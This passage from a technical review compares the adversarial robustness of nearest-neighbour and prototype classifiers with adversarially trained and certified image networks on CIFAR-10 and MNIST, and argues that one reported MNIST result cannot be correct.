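| Same label for every image | 50% | 50% | 50% |

1-NN trailed the best TRADES networks by 15 points in l-infinity but led them by 25 points in l2. It did better on average over the two norms (55.8% against 50.6%), and did as well or better on 36 of the 45 pairs. Indexing the training images for 1-NN took a third of a second, while training a TRADES network took about two hours.

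The last row, which is not from the paper, is a classifier that always gives the same label. It is right on half the images in a balanced pair, and no attack can change its answer. In the l2 column, it beats every network and trails 1-NN by only three points. The networks therefore did very badly on the l2 test, but the result doesn't show that 1-NN did well. Stopping ordinary training early raised robust accuracy, possibly because a barely trained network may behave like the constant classifier and give most images the same label.

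The l2 test also favours 1-NN. Two of the three versions of TRADES had trained only against l-infinity attacks, which can't change any colour value in a pixel by more than 8/255. With an l2 budget of 1.74, an attacker can turn a black pixel completely white. RobustBench's l2 leaderboard uses a much smaller budget, 0.5. The mismatch in training can't fully explain the result, though, because adding l2 attacks to the training raised l2 robust accuracy by less than a percentage point.

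On the training images, 1-NN was 100% robust in both norms, compared with 29.3% (l2) and 74.6% (l-infinity) for the best TRADES networks. Hagai and Weiss take this as evidence that adversarial training fails even on training images. This is a fair criticism of the networks but little evidence in favour of 1-NN, because each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

They also tested 69 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench on all ten classes. 1-NN was more robust than almost all of them at an l2 radius of 1.74. But all 69 had been trained against l-infinity attacks, and some had very little l2 robustness at this radius. One TRADES network kept over 54% accuracy under l-infinity attacks but less than 5% under l2 attacks, which is below the 10% a constant classifier gets with ten classes.

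An earlier comparison also favoured nearest neighbours, because it tested them on adversarial images made to fool the networks. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* reports that on these MNIST images, nearest neighbours were about as robust as an adversarially trained network up to an l-infinity radius of 0.3, and more robust beyond it. When the attack targeted nearest neighbours directly, the altered images began to look like digits of the target class.

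### An impossible result on MNIST

Hagai and Weiss first published results for the CIFAR-10 pairs only. A later version added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and an l2 radius of 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The table gives average robust accuracy on test images.

| Data | Classifier | l2, radius 8.4 | l-infinity, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-NN | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES, best settings | 0.7% | 97.1% |
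| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES, best settings | 2.1% | 79.1% |

The MNIST figures for 1-NN are inconsistent. Any change of at most 0.3 per pixel has an l2 length of at most 8.4, so an l2 attacker can make every change that the l-infinity attacker can. Robust accuracy therefore can't be higher under l2 than under l-infinity, yet the reported figure is six points higher. Each problem used 100 test images, and different random samples for the two norms could explain a gap of a point or two, but not six. At least one of the figures is therefore not exact, although the paper reports both as exact.

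The l2 figure also looks far too high compared with the results of Wang and colleagues, who computed exact margins for 1-NN with Euclidean distance on all ten digits. They found that 1-NN fails on 94.5% of the test images at a radius of 2.5. Voráček and Hein used their own method and found similar robust accuracy for 1-NN, with 52.1% at radius 1.5 and 23.7% at radius 2, compared with 47.9% and 21.2% for Wang and colleagues.

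These results do not strictly rule out 85.4%, because telling two digits apart is easier than telling ten apart. An image's ten-class margin is the smallest of its margins against each of the nine other digits. If every failing image failed against only one other digit, the average failure rate per pair at radius 2.5 would be 94.5%/9, or 10.5%.

But no classifier could reach 85.4% at this radius. MNIST pixels average about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the pixels of a typical image add up to about 102. The squared difference between two values from 0 to 1 is never larger than their sum. The squared distance between two typical images is therefore at most 204, so they are at most 14.3 apart. The image halfway between them is within 7.2 of both. A classifier can give it only one label, so if the two images show different digits, no classifier can be robust at radius 8.4 on both.

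This limits any classifier to roughly 50% on a balanced pair. Unusually bright images can escape the limit, but there are far too few to raise the average over 45 pairs to 85.4%. Because of the same limit, no network can achieve the l2 robustness that TRADES was trained for on MNIST. This probably explains why training on both l2 and l-infinity attacks failed there, leaving the networks with an l-infinity robust accuracy of 5.8%.

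### What might have gone wrong

Pixel scaling is one possible cause. The radii match pixel values between 0 and 1, but a common preprocessing step divides MNIST pixels by their standard deviation, about 0.31. If 1-NN used images scaled this way, distances would be 3.2 times as large, and a radius of 8.4 would equal 2.6 on the original scale. But if both norms used the same scaled images, scaling would not explain why accuracy was higher in l2 than in l-infinity.

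Another possibility is that Hagai and Weiss computed their 1-NN results from squared distances. They searched for neighbours with the software library FAISS, which returns squared Euclidean distances. They describe the results as exact, but they prove only the half-gap certificate, a lower bound that holds only for unsquared distances. If an image is 6 from its own class and 8 from the other, its half-gap (half the difference between the distances) is 1. Half the difference between the squares is 14, so using squared distances would wrongly count the image as robust at radius 8.4.

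This is only a guess. The paper doesn't say how the distances entered the calculation, and the half-gap can't have produced both columns of the table. The half-gap certifies an l2 radius of 8.4 exactly when it certifies an l-infinity radius of 0.3, so the two accuracies would have been equal. The error remains unexplained, but the code is public, and rerunning it on a single pair of digits might reveal the cause.

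The CIFAR-10 results don't break either rule, but they may share the problem. Voráček and Hein found that the accuracy of 1-NN on all ten CIFAR-10 classes falls from 35.7% to 25.7% at an l2 radius of 0.25, a loss of 28% of its correct answers. Hagai and Weiss report nearly the same proportional loss (29%) at a radius seven times as large. Margins are larger in two-class problems, so the difference in radius is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove an error.

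### Learned metrics and prototypes against certified networks

Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN under their robust metric, ARML, with two kinds of certified network. One was an ordinary network certified by CROWN, a verifier based on relaxed bounds, and the other used randomised smoothing. Smoothing made the networks more robust but less accurate, while ARML was no less accurate than earlier learned metrics.

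The ordinary network is a weak baseline, because it isn't trained to have large certificates. Stronger networks do much better than ARML. On MNIST, ARML has an exact robust accuracy of 54.5% at an l2 radius of 1.5, while a smoothed network in the comparison by Voráček and Hein has a certified accuracy of 81.8% at the same radius.

Voráček and Hein compared their robust prototypes with networks built or trained to have large certificates. The table shows l2 results on MNIST. "Attack" is accuracy under attack. For prototypes and 1-NN, it equals the certified accuracy because the certified accuracy is exact. σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise.

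| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 1.58 | Attack, 1.58 | Certified, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust prototypes | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| GloRo network | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | 81.9% | – |
| Network with orthogonal layers | 98.1% | – | 61.0% | 75.5% | – |
| Smoothed network, σ = 0.5 | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | – | 0% |
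| Smoothed network, σ = 1 | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | – | 44.9% |

At radius 1.58, the prototypes have a better guarantee than any network in the comparison, but they may not be more robust. GloRo's true robust accuracy is between 62.8% and 81.9%, so it could be higher or lower than the prototypes' 73.0%. The prototypes' advantage is that their robust accuracy can be computed exactly.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that smoothing can certify, so its 0% at radius 2 doesn't mean that the network is fragile.

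Voráček and Hein also measured robustness to several norms at once, the property for which Hagai and Weiss recommend 1-NN. The attacker could choose between an l1 change of 1, an l2 change of 0.3 and an l-infinity change of 0.1. On MNIST, robust accuracy was exactly 85.8% for the prototypes and at least 78.3% for 1-NN. A network trained for robustness in several norms had a certified accuracy of 79.2% and an accuracy of 87.6% under attack. On CIFAR-10, with different radii, the network did better, with a certified accuracy of 35.4% compared with 32.7% for the prototypes and at least 22.5% for 1-NN.

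Deep networks are clearly more robust than prototype classifiers to l-infinity attacks on MNIST. At radius 0.3, robust prototypes that use l-infinity distance have a certified accuracy of 78.7%, and GLVQ reaches 80.8%, while the two best networks reach 93.1% and 93.0%. At radius 0.4, the robust prototypes fall to 65.6%, while one of those networks still has 87.4%. Each unit in the network with 93.1% computes the l-infinity distance from its input to a learned point. Stacking such units in layers gave much better results than a single layer of prototypes.

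### A distance closer to human perception

Raw pixel distance works poorly on photographs, so Voráček and Hein also trained prototypes with LPIPS, a distance that agrees better with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between two images' features in a fixed network, here AlexNet, after the features at each position are rescaled to a fixed length. The attacker's budget is also measured in LPIPS, so the guarantee applies to changes that are small in LPIPS but not necessarily in pixel values.

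The rescaling helps with certification. It places the features on spheres, and AlexNet's features are never negative, so an attacker can't reach most points in feature space. Suppose there are two features, the input and its own prototype are at (1, 0), and the other prototype is at (0, 1). The nearest point on the boundary, where the two features are equal, is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71. No image can reach that point, because its length is 0.71 and every image's features have length 1. The nearest boundary point that an image could reach is (0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 0.77. In the full problem, finding this distance is a non-convex minimisation, so Voráček and Hein use a lower bound on the distance, which still certifies many more images than the ordinary formula.

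The resulting classifier was 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy against LPIPS attacks was 40.5%, and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried was 70.3%. A ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues had adversarially trained for LPIPS was 71.6% accurate, but only 9.8% accurate under attack.

This robustness didn't extend to ordinary pixel changes. Accuracy under l2 attacks fell to 29% at radius 0.25 and to zero at radius 1. Under l-infinity attacks it was 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255, where the most robust network on RobustBench keeps 75.28%. Prototypes on raw pixels are only 49.2% accurate without an attack, but they keep 36.4% at an l2 radius of 0.25, more than the LPIPS prototypes do. AlexNet's features made the classifier much more accurate but also let small pixel changes move an image a long way in LPIPS.

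### Different classifiers on the same features

Most of these comparisons change the features and the decision rule together, so they can't show which one makes a classifier robust. Khan and colleagues separated the two by training a small convolutional network with a linear classifier on top, then freezing the network and fitting a support vector machine and GLVQ prototypes to the same features. They did this with an ordinary network and with one trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

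Training can limit a network's Lipschitz constant by adding random Gaussian noise to each training image and penalising the network if the features move more than L times as far as the image does, for a chosen L. This needs only one extra image per training example, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training. However, random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so the true Lipschitz constant can be much larger than L. The resulting networks have no certificate of robustness.

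Prototypes with Lipschitz training were the most robust of the six combinations. On MNIST they kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at an l-infinity radius of 0.2, while accuracy collapsed for all three classifiers on ordinary features. The choice of classifier therefore made some difference, but only after Lipschitz training had made the features less sensitive to small changes.

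This experiment did not include adversarially trained networks, which do far better. In Hagai and Weiss's MNIST tests, the best TRADES networks kept 97.1% accuracy at the larger radius of 0.3, although on easier two-class problems. Khan and colleagues also used attacks weaker than AutoAttack, so the 52.9% may be too high.

### Accuracy sets a ceiling

Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because an image the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error even without an attack. 1-NN on raw pixels is 35.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than that at any radius or in any norm. The best RobustBench network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, more than twice as high.

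At small radii, most of the gap between 1-NN and certified networks comes from 1-NN's lower accuracy without an attack. At an l2 radius of 0.25, 1-NN keeps 72% of the correct answers it gives without an attack. LipNeXt, trained without generated images, keeps at least 69% of its correct answers at a slightly larger radius, 0.28. The two are about equally stable on the images they classify correctly, but LipNeXt gets 85.0% of the images right and 1-NN only 35.7%, so 1-NN would be far behind even if it lost no correct answers to attacks.

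Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows because it compares images pixel by pixel. For example, an image might show a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, on a black background. Shifting the line sideways by one pixel changes the image by an l2 distance of √40, or about 6.3, while erasing it changes the image by √20, or about 4.5. The original is therefore closer to an empty image than to the shifted copy. On MNIST the problem is mild, because the digits are centred on a plain background and the dataset contains many similar examples of each. In photographs, position, lighting and background all vary, and 1-NN needs a stored example close to every combination. In Prach and Lampert's guarantee, the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

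Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about photographs, and a result on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes is weak evidence about ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1-NN on raw pixels for image classification, but they hope that 1-NN in another feature space could be both accurate and robust. It would be robust to pixel changes only if small changes to the image produced small changes in that space, which was not the case for the LPIPS features.
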